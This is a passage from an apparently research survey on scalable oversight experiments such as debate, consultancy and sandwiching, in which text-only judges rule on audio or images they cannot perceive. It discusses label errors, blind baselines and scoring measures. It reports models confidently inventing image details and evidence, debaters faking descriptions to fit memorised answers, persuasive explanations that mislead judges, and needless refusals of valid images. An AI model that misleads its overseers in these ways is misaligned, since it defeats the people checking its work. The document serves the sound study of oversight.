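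Adding a correct transcript can make a model less accurate at judging audio. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-Audio, an older model, which of two clips had the faster speaker. It was right 46.9% of the time from the audio alone and 39.1% with an accurate transcript added, while people were right 77.8% of the time. On a different task, deciding whether two pronunciations of a word matched, the transcript raised the model's accuracy from 46.0% to 63.0%.

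### Describing sound to a text-only judge

Software can measure the tone of voice that a transcript omits and describe it in text. Chandra and colleagues built TRACE, a system that uses such descriptions to compare two spoken replies. It first runs a set of inexpensive tools on each recording and collects their output in a text "blueprint", which contains the transcript, estimates of sound quality, and descriptions of pitch, emotion and accent. A text-only model then reads both blueprints and gives separate verdicts on content, voice quality and paralinguistics, which a fixed rule combines into an overall verdict.

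On paralinguistics, TRACE raised accuracy from the transcript judge's 29.8% to 39.6% on SpeakBench, and from 35.4% to 48.1% on S2S-Arena. Overall accuracy rose from 62.7% to 68.6% on SpeakBench and from 45.9% to 57.0% on S2S-Arena, and TRACE was also more accurate overall than the judge that heard the audio. The rule for combining verdicts was tailored to each dataset, but TRACE kept its lead when the researchers replaced that rule with a majority vote for every judge. Its accuracy on paralinguistics was still far below the agreement between human raters, which was 82% on SpeakBench and 75% on S2S-Arena.

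A blueprint resembles a scene graph, except that error-prone software writes it after the fact. To find out which parts of a blueprint a judge uses, Park and colleagues wrote their own for the emotion clips. Given only acoustic descriptions such as "mean pitch is high", the six judges scored 13–19%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing. When the blueprints also included the output of an emotion classifier, five of the judges scored exactly 80%, the classifier's own accuracy. When the researchers put in a wrong emotion instead, accuracy fell to 0–3%. For five judges, it stayed at or below 10% even when they could also hear the recording.

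These judges, then, copied the classifier on emotion, so a text-only overseer may be no more reliable than the tool that names the emotion. This doesn't show that all of TRACE's improvement came from copying, because its blueprints describe replies to varied requests, while the actors in Park's clips say only two neutral sentences.

The judges were better at rejecting wrong language labels in blueprints. Park and colleagues attribute this to the judges' ability to hear the language. But the transcript in the blueprint also reveals the language, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 100% with a wrong label and no recording. A simpler explanation is that a judge can reject a false label when something else in the text contradicts it. A text-only judge could do the same if the blueprint contains independent evidence that the judge knows how to interpret. The statement "Mean pitch is high" apparently did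 not provide such evidence.

Another option is to tell the judge how far to trust each measurement. *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used about 300 human-labelled comparisons to find out which acoustic measurements agreed with listeners. It turned the measurements into probabilities that listeners would prefer one clip, prefer the other or call a tie, and gave these to an audio model as hints it could overrule. The model's agreement with people on specific qualities, such as timing and emotion, rose by 6.3 points, but its overall choices showed no detectable change. For audio artifacts, no measurement was better than guessing from how often each verdict occurred, so the hint was "unknown". The model also heard the recordings, so it remains untested whether such probabilities would help a judge who can't. Huo and colleagues also found that persuasive explanations could accompany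 wrong verdicts, so an overseer who has only the explanations could be misled.

### A debate study that nobody seems to have run

TRACE comes closest to oversight by a judge who cannot hear, but its judge reads measurements and has nobody to question. No published study seems to have tested debate or consultancy in which the speakers hear a recording and the judge does not. The existing datasets would be enough for a simple study of this kind.

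An experimenter could generate 400 new scenes with CLEAR2's method and ask one question about each, offering the computed answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as "fifth" and "third". Borrowing from Miller and colleagues, they would use each question and pair of answers twice, with one scene where "fifth" is right and another where "third" is. A judge who reads only the question and answers would then score 50% on average. Two audio models that hear the scene would debate the answers before a text-only judge. The same judge would also decide after consultancy with randomly assigned sides. With 400 scenes, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so a judge who reached 60% would be clearly above chance.

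The audio models should first answer the questions on their own to confirm they are accurate enough to inform the judge. The experimenter can then check the debaters' claims against the list of notes, as with a scene graph.

Miller and colleagues' speech items would suit a second experiment in which the judge also gets the transcript. The judge cannot tell from the transcript which reply is right, so any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the debaters' arguments about tone. Most current audio models would be weak debaters here, since even Gemini-3-Pro chose correctly only 65.3% of the time after hearing one version. The experimenter could let the debaters hear both versions and tell them which one the user spoke. That would be closer to the matching task on which Gemini-3-Pro scored 91.0%, and the debaters would more often know which side was right.

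## When can hand-labelled photographs and charts serve as the answer key?

A photograph doesn't come with a list of the objects in it, so a person or a model has to label them. This allows researchers to use realistic pictures, but some of the labels will be wrong. A few wrong labels can ruin a comparison between oversight methods whose results differ by a few percentage points, but they do little harm when the difference is large.

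### Where the labels come from

Oversight studies usually borrow question sets that other researchers built to compare vision-language models. Adhikari and Lapata used three of them for their debates. MME has yes/no questions on 14 kinds of perception and cognition task. MMMU has college-level questions, mostly multiple-choice, from exams, quizzes and textbooks in many subjects. MathVista contains mathematical questions about pictures. According to *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026), its 6,141 items come from 28 older datasets and three new ones, so its labels reflect the standards of many teams. Adhikari and Lapata left out the free-form questions in MMMU and MathVista to simplify scoring. A program can easily check "option C", but it may fail to match "0.5" with "1/2".

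Other studies use charts and medical images. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ChartQA, its harder successor ChartQAPro, and two medical sets, VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA. ChartQA has 9,608 questions written by people and 23,111 generated by machine, according to *RefChartQA* (2025). Clinicians wrote the questions and answers about radiology images in VQA-RAD, while a language model wrote those in PMC-VQA from figure captions in medical papers.

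### How many labels are wrong

For *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned collection of 33 datasets, the DatologyAI team ran 27 small vision-language models on every question. When all 27 failed a question, the team gave it to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, along with the official answer. The team then removed the questions that GPT-5.2 flagged as mislabelled, ambiguous or too blurry to answer.

| Dataset | Questions | Failed by all 27 models | Removed |
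|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 2,500 | 57 | 36 (1.4%) |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 59 | 48 (4.8%) |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 (17.2%) |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 (24.3%) |

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, so its figure doesn't apply to MMMU. Comparable figures for VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA seem to be missing.

This kind of audit misses any wrong label that at least one model matches, which is a serious weakness for yes/no questions. If the 27 models were each right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would all contradict only about 1 in 400 wrong yes/no labels. Real models share some mistakes, which would raise that rate, but a low removal rate would still be weak evidence that the labels in a set like MME are right.

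GPT-5.2 may also have removed good questions, a risk that the DatologyAI team accepted. It rejected 48 of the 59 MathVista questions that every model had failed. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share of faulty questions when people did the checking. In *MMGist*, they audited 18 datasets, including MMMU and MathVista, and 12 models failed 695 of the questions on every attempt. The human checkers confirmed a fault in only 27.8% of these, and the rest were just hard.

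From 23,250 questions, Yuan and colleagues removed those that models could often answer without the picture and those that nearly every model got right with it. In the remaining 8,831, a panel of models and then human experts confirmed 1,569 faulty questions, or 18%. The faults include wrong labels, ambiguous questions and answers that scoring software might misread. The share in the original collection is probably much lower, because a label that nearly every model agrees with is seldom wrong. But models rarely disagree about such easy questions, so a debate study would mostly use the harder ones and face a share closer to 18%.

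### What a wrong label does to a score

Suppose a judge is right about a yes/no question with probability $a$, and the label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the judge. The verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

If $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, the judge scores 0.905. A judge who is always right scores 0.95, and one who flips a coin still scores 0.5.

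If a fraction $e$ of the labels on two-option questions is wrong, the measured difference in accuracy between methods is multiplied by $1-2e$. With 5% of labels wrong, methods with true accuracies of 95% and 85% would score 90.5% and 81.5%, so a gap of ten points becomes nine. Detecting the difference as reliably as with perfect labels then takes about 1.2 times as many questions, or about 2.4 times as many if 18% of labels are wrong. The loss is a little smaller for questions with more than two options, because a judge who picks a wrong option will often pick a different one from the mistaken label. With four options and random mistakes, the factor is $1-\tfrac{4}{3}e$.

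An experimenter who knows $e$ can calculate the true accuracy, $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$. Estimating $e$ requires rechecking a random sample of labels. If people rechecked 400 labels and found 20 errors, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about two points, and a measured score of 90.5% would correspond to a true accuracy between about 93% and 97%. Rechecking only suspicious questions doesn't give this estimate. For example, the corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, come from questions where one system's confident answer disagreed with the label, so the error rate of the whole set is still unknown.

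The formula also holds only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. Suppose a hurried annotator labels a green banana "yellow". A judge who guesses from general knowledge also answers "yellow" and is marked right, while a judge whose debaters describe the picture accurately answers "green" and is marked wrong. If 5% of yes/no labels are wrong, two methods that are each right 90% of the time could, in the worst case, score 85% and 95%.

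Holding debates only on questions where models disagree can raise the share of wrong labels, because unclear pictures confuse both annotators and models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and two models disagree on 200 of the questions, including 30 with wrong labels. The label error rate in the debates is then 15% instead of 5%, and measured differences between methods shrink by 30% instead of 10%.

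### What the label leaves out

Some questions make a poor test even if their labels are correct. MathVista's 1,000-question set has 49 questions about the age gap between two people in a photograph. Answering them requires knowing who the people are and when they were born. *Label-free steering* (2026), which describes a method of training models without labels, reports that the original model got none of them right, mostly because it replied that the gap could not be determined. After training, it answered "0" every time and was right once. Under these labels, a judge who trusted the honest refusals would get one fewer question right than a judge who trusted the guesses.

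The label also covers only the final answer. If a chart question has the answer "2015", a debater might argue that the bar for 2015 reaches 42 and the bar for 2014 only 38. The label doesn't show whether either number is right. *RefChartQA* marks the parts of a chart that support the answer, but this worked for 82.7% of ChartQA's machine-generated questions and only 39.7% of the human-written ones, some of which had several valid choices of evidence.

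The experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a known mistake. *MMErroR* (2026) describes a test that draws on MMMU, MathVista and other sets and puts one deliberate error of perception, knowledge, comprehension or logic in each piece of reasoning. The experimenter then knows what the judge should object to, though planted errors, like assigned lies, may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

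Charts can also have scene graphs, as CLEVR scenes do. *ChartGalaxy++* (2026) provides them for real and synthetic charts. Two experts checked 1,000 of these graphs and found that 99.8% of the listed elements were correct and only 0.2% of the elements on the page were missing. Software could check most of a debater's claims about bars and labels against a list that accurate. The contents of a photograph are much harder to list, because there is no natural limit to what somebody could mention.

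### Questions that the models have seen before

As with CLEVR, a model may have been trained on the public questions and answers. Adhikari and Lapata had to use the validation sets of their three benchmarks because the test sets were not public, and public answers are the most likely to be in a model's training data.

This contamination affects both the debater and the judge. A debater may recite a remembered answer and invent a description of the picture to match, so its arguments don't reflect what it sees. The text-only judge may also recognise the question and remember the answer, in which case its correct verdict is wrongly attributed to the debate. The judge's score without the picture doesn't show how much it remembers. Yuan and colleagues found that five models got 51.2% of MMMU right from the text alone, but that figure combines memory with lucky guesses, general knowledge and questions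 whose wording reveals the answer.

Wrong labels are a better clue to whether a model has seen the answer key. If it keeps choosing the official answer where the picture plainly shows something else, it probably has. The surest remedy is to take new photographs, have two people label each one independently, and keep the set private. This costs far more per question than generating another CLEVR scene.

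### What filtering removes

Researchers often filter out bad labels, as Cai and colleagues did for JUPE, a benchmark that tests whether explanations sway judges that can see the picture. They sampled about 300 questions from each of six datasets and removed any that GPT-5.4 got wrong or flagged for a poor image, ambiguous wording or a wrong label. From the rest, they chose 180 for the main test and 70 very easy ones to pair with deliberately wrong answers.

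Suppose a filter like this is applied to 1,000 yes/no questions, 50 of which have wrong labels, using a strong model that is right 90% of the time. The filter keeps the 855 questions where the label and the model are both right, and the 5 where both are wrong. The share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 0.6%. But 95 of the 140 questions it removes had correct labels. The strong model got those 95 wrong, so they are the questions where it most needs an overseer.

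Passing the filter once doesn't mean a model can answer the question reliably. GPT-5.4 later got only 58.9% of JUPE's 180 main questions right. It had used extended thinking during the filtering, which may explain part of the difference.

A model that helps choose the questions may also gain an unfair advantage. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns that cleaning a benchmark with one model can favour similar models. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), which relabelled 50,000 ImageNet photographs and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, gives a similar warning about using agreement among models to decide which labels are good. An oversight study should therefore avoid using the same model to filter the questions and to judge the answers, or at least also report scores on the unfiltered questions.

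Some experiments need a much stricter filter. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when the picture does. They needed questions for which they could edit the picture to reverse the right answer and then verify the edit. Only 16 questions from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, were suitable. With 16 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 24 points, and they treated both sets as secondary evidence. The 16 MathVista questions all came from FigureQA, a collection of computer-drawn charts, so they show little about how judges handle photographs.

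When Yuan and colleagues filtered their dataset down to 31% of the original questions, the average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, so accuracy on a filtered set doesn't apply to the full dataset. The models' ranking hardly changed, but it is unknown whether rankings of oversight methods are equally stable.

### GQA: photographs with scene graphs

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applies the method behind CLEVR to real photographs. The photographs come from Visual Genome, a collection that people had labelled by hand with scene graphs. These graphs list objects, usually with one to three attributes each, and relations such as "on" or "holding". Because the annotators had used their own words, Hudson and Manning merged the terms into 2,690 classes. They also used object-detection software, word statistics and manual checks to remove relations that looked wrong, and added positions such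 as left and right.

A generator then filled in 524 question patterns, each with a functional program. For "What color is the apple on the white table?", the program finds the tables, selects the white one, finds the apple on it and looks up the apple's colour. To avoid ambiguity, the generator wrote "the apple" without further description only if detection software confirmed that there was just one. It also avoided questions such as "What is on the table?", which tend to have several right answers. It produced 22 million questions about 113,000 photographs.

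Hudson and Manning discarded most of these questions to make the answers more evenly distributed, which left 1.7 million. The answers still follow the real world to some extent, unlike CLEVR's random colours. If red apples outnumber green ones in the photographs, "red" remains the more common answer, but by a smaller margin.

The main weakness of hand-labelled scene graphs is that they may be incomplete. A CLEVR scene graph lists every object in the picture, but a GQA annotator may overlook a cup, and the recorded answer to "Are there any cups to the left of the tray?" could then be "no" when it should be "yes". The question generator makes such questions harder by asking about objects that would plausibly appear in the scene, which are also the objects most likely to be present but unlisted.

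No independent audit seems to have measured how often the key is wrong, but human scores give a rough idea. Hudson and Manning asked five crowd workers each of 4,000 questions and took the majority answer. On questions with two possible answers, the majority matched the key 91.2% of the time. If the majority was always right, the key is wrong on 8.8% of those questions. If the majority was right 95% of the time, the formula for measured accuracy puts the share of wrong answers in the key at about 4%.

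A debate study could use GQA's graphs to check individual claims, as long as the checking software can return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". "The mug is red" is true if the graph lists a red mug and false if the only mug is blue, but "the mug is chipped" is unknown if nobody recorded the mug's condition. People could then look at the photograph to settle the unknown claims that the judge relied on. Hudson and Manning kept the scene graphs for the test set hidden, so the experimenter would have to use GQA's public photographs, which current models may well have trained on.

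## How is an overseer without the input scored?

Scoring starts with the *blind baseline*, the accuracy a judge reaches from the question alone, with no picture, recording or help. A judge who is right 70% of the time after a debate has gained from it if the blind baseline is 50%, but not if the wording of the questions is enough to reach 70%.

### What the question gives away

*Question-conditional bias* means that some wordings go with some answers more often than others. Johnson and colleagues measured it in CLEVR with two programs that never received the picture. The first always gave the most common answer for each type of question. The second, a small neural network, learned from 700,000 training questions which answers tend to follow which words.

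On questions about one attribute of one object, the simple program and the network both did about as well as random guessing (50% for size, 12.5% for colour, 50% for material and 33.3% for shape). On questions about whether something exists, the simple program scored 50% and the network 60%. The network probably did better because longer descriptions fit fewer objects, so the answer to "Is there a large red cube?" is "no" more often than the answer to "Is there a red cube?"

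Counting questions have a much higher floor. The answer can be any number from zero to ten, so a random guess would be right about 9% of the time, but the simple program scored 35% and the network 42%. Both beat chance because the generator can't fully even out the counts, so small numbers remain common answers.

The floor also depends on the options the judge is given. A judge guessing between "red" and "blue" is right half the time, compared with an eighth of the time when guessing among eight colors. If the options are one cube and seven, the judge can say "one" and usually be right, because that count is more common. An experimenter can reduce this problem by pairing counts that are about equally common. The experimenter should also measure the blind baseline with the same judge, options and instructions as the debate.

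### Refusals and lucky guesses

Current models often decline to answer when the input is missing, so their scores understate how well they could do without it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 522 images and video clips with questions about things a scene only implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% of the time with the media and 6.6% without.

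Without the media, the model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once. That is close to chance, since three coin flips on each of 77 two-way questions would be right all three times on about ten and at least once on about 67. A few questions also contained their own answer. One asked what had created "the muddy channel that the rescue workers are clearing", and the model replied that it was a flash flood or a mudflow, then made up uprooted trees as evidence.

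The 6.6% is probably too low a floor for an oversight study. Guo and colleagues told the blind model not to guess if it lacked information, but a judge at the end of a debate has to pick an answer.

Refusals had a larger effect in *ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), which put 1,000 questions about Spanish recordings to three text-only models. Random guessing would score 23%. Qwen3-4B scored 41.0%, but Gemma-4-31B scored only 23.8% and Gemma-4-12B 19.5%. Gemma-4-31B refused 53% of the questions and Gemma-4-12B refused 32%, and each refusal counted as an error. If Gemma-4-31B had guessed at random on the questions it refused, it would have scored about 36%. Its low score is mostly due to refusals, so a study that used it as the floor would credit the oversight method with points that the judge could have got by guessing.

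### Mirage answers

Models may also do the opposite and describe a picture that nobody gave them, which *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls the *mirage effect*. The researchers asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of the kind that benchmarks often use raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

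These answers are often right. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70–80% of their normal accuracy without any images, although part of that accuracy is due to chance, as with the audio benchmarks.

The wording of the prompt also changes the blind baseline. Asadi and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's answers when the prompt left out the image without comment and when it said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The model was less accurate on most types of question when asked to guess. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns in the dataset that it does not use when guessing openly. Whatever the cause, a baseline from a prompt that asks for a guess may be too low, so it would be safer to report scores from both prompts.

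Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to training. The usual training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches a model what to do with one. Training also does little to penalise a model for ignoring the picture if the question already predicts the answer. Let $A$ be the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. The best model that ignores images has a training loss only

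$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V)$$

above the best model that uses them. This is the information that the picture adds once the question is known. For the colour of a CLEVR cube, which is equally likely to be any of eight colours, it is three bits. For the colour of a banana it is close to zero.

An overseer who cannot see the picture has trouble spotting a mirage, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between mirages and real descriptions. An experimenter can check whether debaters depend on the picture by giving them a blank or wrong one and seeing whether they object. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline such pictures. Across 15 training runs, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. However, some models also declined valid images, and in four runs of one model, the rate of these needless refusals ranged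 from 3.5% to 25%.

A model may also ignore a picture that it does have. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output does not show this directly, so it compares the model's answers with and without the image instead. The comparison can mislead, because a model that uses a picture of a red mug will give the same answer as one that guesses "red".

### Filtering can push the floor below chance

One response is to delete every question that a model can answer without the input. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and kept only 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. Many of the deleted questions were probably sound. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58% of the time, so this filter would delete more than half of the questions even if all of them required the input.

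Filtering also leaves an unusual set of questions, those where the obvious guess is wrong. MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, has five options per question, so random guessing should score 20%. After filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% even with the images. In a debate study on such a set, the judge's initial guesses would be mostly wrong, so any method that made the judge ignore them would seem to help. Experimenters should therefore measure the floor again after filtering, using a fresh run and preferably a model that took no part in the filtering.

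### The ceiling, and the share of the gap that a method closes

The *sighted ceiling* is the accuracy of a comparable judge who receives the whole input. If the judge is human, the experimenter can measure it by showing the picture to other people. A text-only model cannot accept images, so the experimenter has to use a related model that can, or give the text-only judge the scene graph in words. The scene graph gives a cleaner ceiling because the judge stays the same and makes no errors of perception.

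With a floor and a ceiling, a single number can describe how much a method helps:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{blind}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{blind}}.$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 to evaluate strong models trained on a weak model's labels. In an oversight study, a judge who scores 50% without the picture, 70% after a debate and 90% with the picture has recovered $(70-50)/(90-50) = 0.5$ of the gap.

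An error in either the blind score or the sighted score can change this figure a lot. Suppose the questions leak enough that the judge would score 65% blind, but the experimenter assumes 50% because there are two options. The true figure is $(70-65)/(90-65) = 0.2$, but the experimenter reports 0.5. Or suppose the sighted judge reads the picture badly and scores 75% instead of 90%. The figure rises to $(70-50)/(75-50) = 0.8$, although the judge in the debate still gets 30% of the questions wrong. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid if the blind judge beats the sighted one.

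In the ESCUCHA results, the share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. López and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B a machine-made transcript of each recording, which raised its score from 41% to 60%. That gain is 0.39 of the gap to the trained linguist, who scored 90.1%, and 0.57 of the gap to the best audio model, which scored 74.4%. It is 2.2 times the gap to Audio Flamingo 3, which scored only 49.6% with the full audio. A study should report the ratio alongside the three accuracies used to compute it: the overseer's score without help, its score with help, and the ceiling.

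The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) raises this problem about a test set of 500 questions. If each of the three scores comes from a separate set of 500 questions, scores of 50%, 70% and 90% give a ratio of 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.12. Scores of 50%, 55% and 60% also give 0.5, but the margin is about 0.53, so the method might have closed the whole gap or none of it.

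### What accuracy hides

*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's verdict is right. *Selection accuracy* is how often the overseen model puts forward the right answer. The distinction matters in games where models reveal parts of an image. If a consultant picks its own answers and is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything also has a judge accuracy of 90%. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this arrangement "OpenTrust" and point out that it would beat most real protocols on judge accuracy while providing no oversight.

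In a debate, the *win rate* is how often the judge sides with a given debater. Ideally, debaters win when they are right. On the questions where their models disagreed, Adhikari and Lapata found that a debater's win rate rose with its accuracy, in most cases roughly in proportion. This is encouraging, but a debater's win rate can match its accuracy even when the judge often picks the wrong side. Suppose one debater is right in 60 of 100 disputes, its opponent is right in the other 40, and the judge sides with the first debater 60 times. The judge may have picked the right side every time, or may have sided with the first debater in all 40 disputes where it was wrong and in only 20 where it was right, for an accuracy of 20%. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the judge's choice against the correct answer on each question.

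Whether a higher win rate comes with more accurate judging depends on the protocol. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also found that better debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while better consultants did not.

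*Calibration* is how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence. People can be badly calibrated even when they are accurate. Guo and colleagues asked human participants whether they were sure of each answer. Participants were right on 94.1% of the answers they were sure of, and still right on 85.7% of those they were unsure of.

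The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together. It is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A judge who is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 by always claiming 70% confidence, but 0.25 by always claiming 90%, which is the same score a judge would get by saying "50%" every time.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

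When a judge has to accept or reject one proposed answer, there are two ways to be wrong: accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Signal detection theory, which engineers and mathematicians first worked out for radar and psychologists later adapted to the study of perception, separates how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones from how willing the judge is to reject. Let the *correct rejection* rate be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the *false rejection* rate the share of right answers that it rejects. The *discriminability* $d'$ and the *criterion* $c$ are

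$$d' = z(\text{correct rejection}) - z(\text{false rejection}),$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{correct rejection}) + z(\text{false rejection})\,].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A judge with $d' = 0$ cannot tell correct from incorrect. Under this sign convention, a positive $c$ means the judge leans towards rejecting, and a negative $c$ means it leans towards accepting.

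Here are two invented judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 80% | 65% |
| Right answers rejected | 20% | 5% |
| Discriminability $d'$ | 1.68 | 2.03 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0 | −0.63 |
| Accuracy when half the answers are right | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy when 90% of the answers are right | 80% | 92% |

When half the proposed answers are right, judges A and B are equally accurate, but A accepts 20% of the wrong answers and B accepts 35%. When the overseen model is right 90% of the time, B is much more accurate than A, but it still accepts more wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and B accepts 35 of those while A accepts 20. If the judge's purpose is to catch errors, choosing the one with higher accuracy would therefore mean choosing the worse judge.

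B's higher $d'$ means that the problem can be fixed. If B became stricter by moving its criterion to zero, it would reject about 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, and both rates are better than A's. No change of criterion would help a judge whose $d'$ is zero. Cai and colleagues use this split to study judges that read explanations, and warn that overall accuracy can hide worse error detection.

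### Does honesty pay?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy answers the wrong question for anyone who wants to train honest models. A model in training tries to get the judge to believe it, so they ask how much more belief it would win by arguing for the truth. Let $p_\top$ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. The *agent score difference* is

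$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

In their example, a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, which gives a score of about 0.29. The probabilities need not sum to 1 because they come from separate runs. The logarithm is infinite when a probability is zero, so in practice they use a version based on Brier scores, which simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$.

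The table below applies both versions to four invented judges. Each judge hears one consultant, then picks whichever of two answers seems more likely. The judge who believes everything would always pick the consultant's answer.

| Judge | $p_\top$ | $p_\bot$ | Accuracy, sides assigned by coin flip | Accuracy, consultant honest 90% of the time | ASD (log) | ASD (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
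| Believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Credulous | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Suspicious | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 1.39 | 0.6 |
| Discerning | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 1.39 | 1.2 |

The main advantage of the agent score difference is that, unlike judge accuracy, it does not change with the consultant's honesty, and nobody knows how honest future models will be. It also detects the judge who believes everything, because a model gains nothing by telling that judge the truth. But the suspicious judge gets the same logarithmic score as the discerning one, although its verdicts are useless. The score correctly reflects the incentive, since a model would still gain by being honest with the suspicious judge, but anyone who has to act on the verdict also needs to know the judge's accuracy.

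In a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same exchange whichever side is honest, so $p_\bot = 1 - p_\top$ and the agent score difference depends only on how strongly the judge believes the truth. The two measures mainly differ in protocols with one speaker. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of showing that judges are more accurate with debate than with a consultant assigned a random side. Following Kenton and colleagues, they say this may only show that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side half the time. Results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* support them. Judges scored 68% after one consultancy, 75% after reading two opposed consultants together and 77% after a debate, so hearing both sides accounts for most of the difference.

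Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the speakers. On the Brier version, which runs from −2 to 2, debate scored 1.37–1.42 and consultancy 0.28–0.37. The score with no conversation was 1.24, so consultancy rewarded honesty less than letting the judge answer alone. That baseline is high because GPT-4o-mini could solve many of the problems itself. If the judge had to choose between two colours for a CLEVR cube it couldn't see, the baseline would be about zero, and consultancy might look much better by comparison.

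The measure needs a testbed with known answers because someone has to tell the model which side is true. It also assumes that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to lie. Because the score is an average, it can look good even if the model does better on a few questions by lying than by telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future work also look at the worst cases.

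## How is a sandwiching study built on such a testbed?

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) introduced the idea of sandwiching a model between people who know less about a task and people who know more. In one of its examples, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both. They then look for a way to get equally good translations with feedback from people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other. The bilingual speakers can tell them whether they succeeded.

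In the comments on the post, Cotra agreed that the experts and their data should play no part while the less expert group trains the model. The exercise is practice for a time when models know more than any expert, so no expert will be able to help. Another reader suggested that an easy way to find people who can't do a task is to take people who could and give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts, and later studies did both.

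### Labels in place of experts

Bowman and colleagues ran a small sandwiching study with a time limit. Ten people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Five worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. The other five had five minutes per question to work on QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The researchers used the datasets' answer keys instead of hiring experts.

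| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but they were still overconfident. When the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

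Two details weaken the result. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman model could. The researchers also dropped the best participant from each group, because these two people scored 84% and 89% without help, too high for participants who were meant to be less capable than the model. That reason is sensible, but the exclusions may have removed people whom the assistant would not have helped.

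### Hidden passages and verified quotations

Bowman's participants could still search the story, and many asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked it up. The judge in a hidden-passage study can't check quotations this way because they never get the story.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023, using human debaters and a story hidden from the judges. They hired half of New York University's debate team, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and better calibrated.

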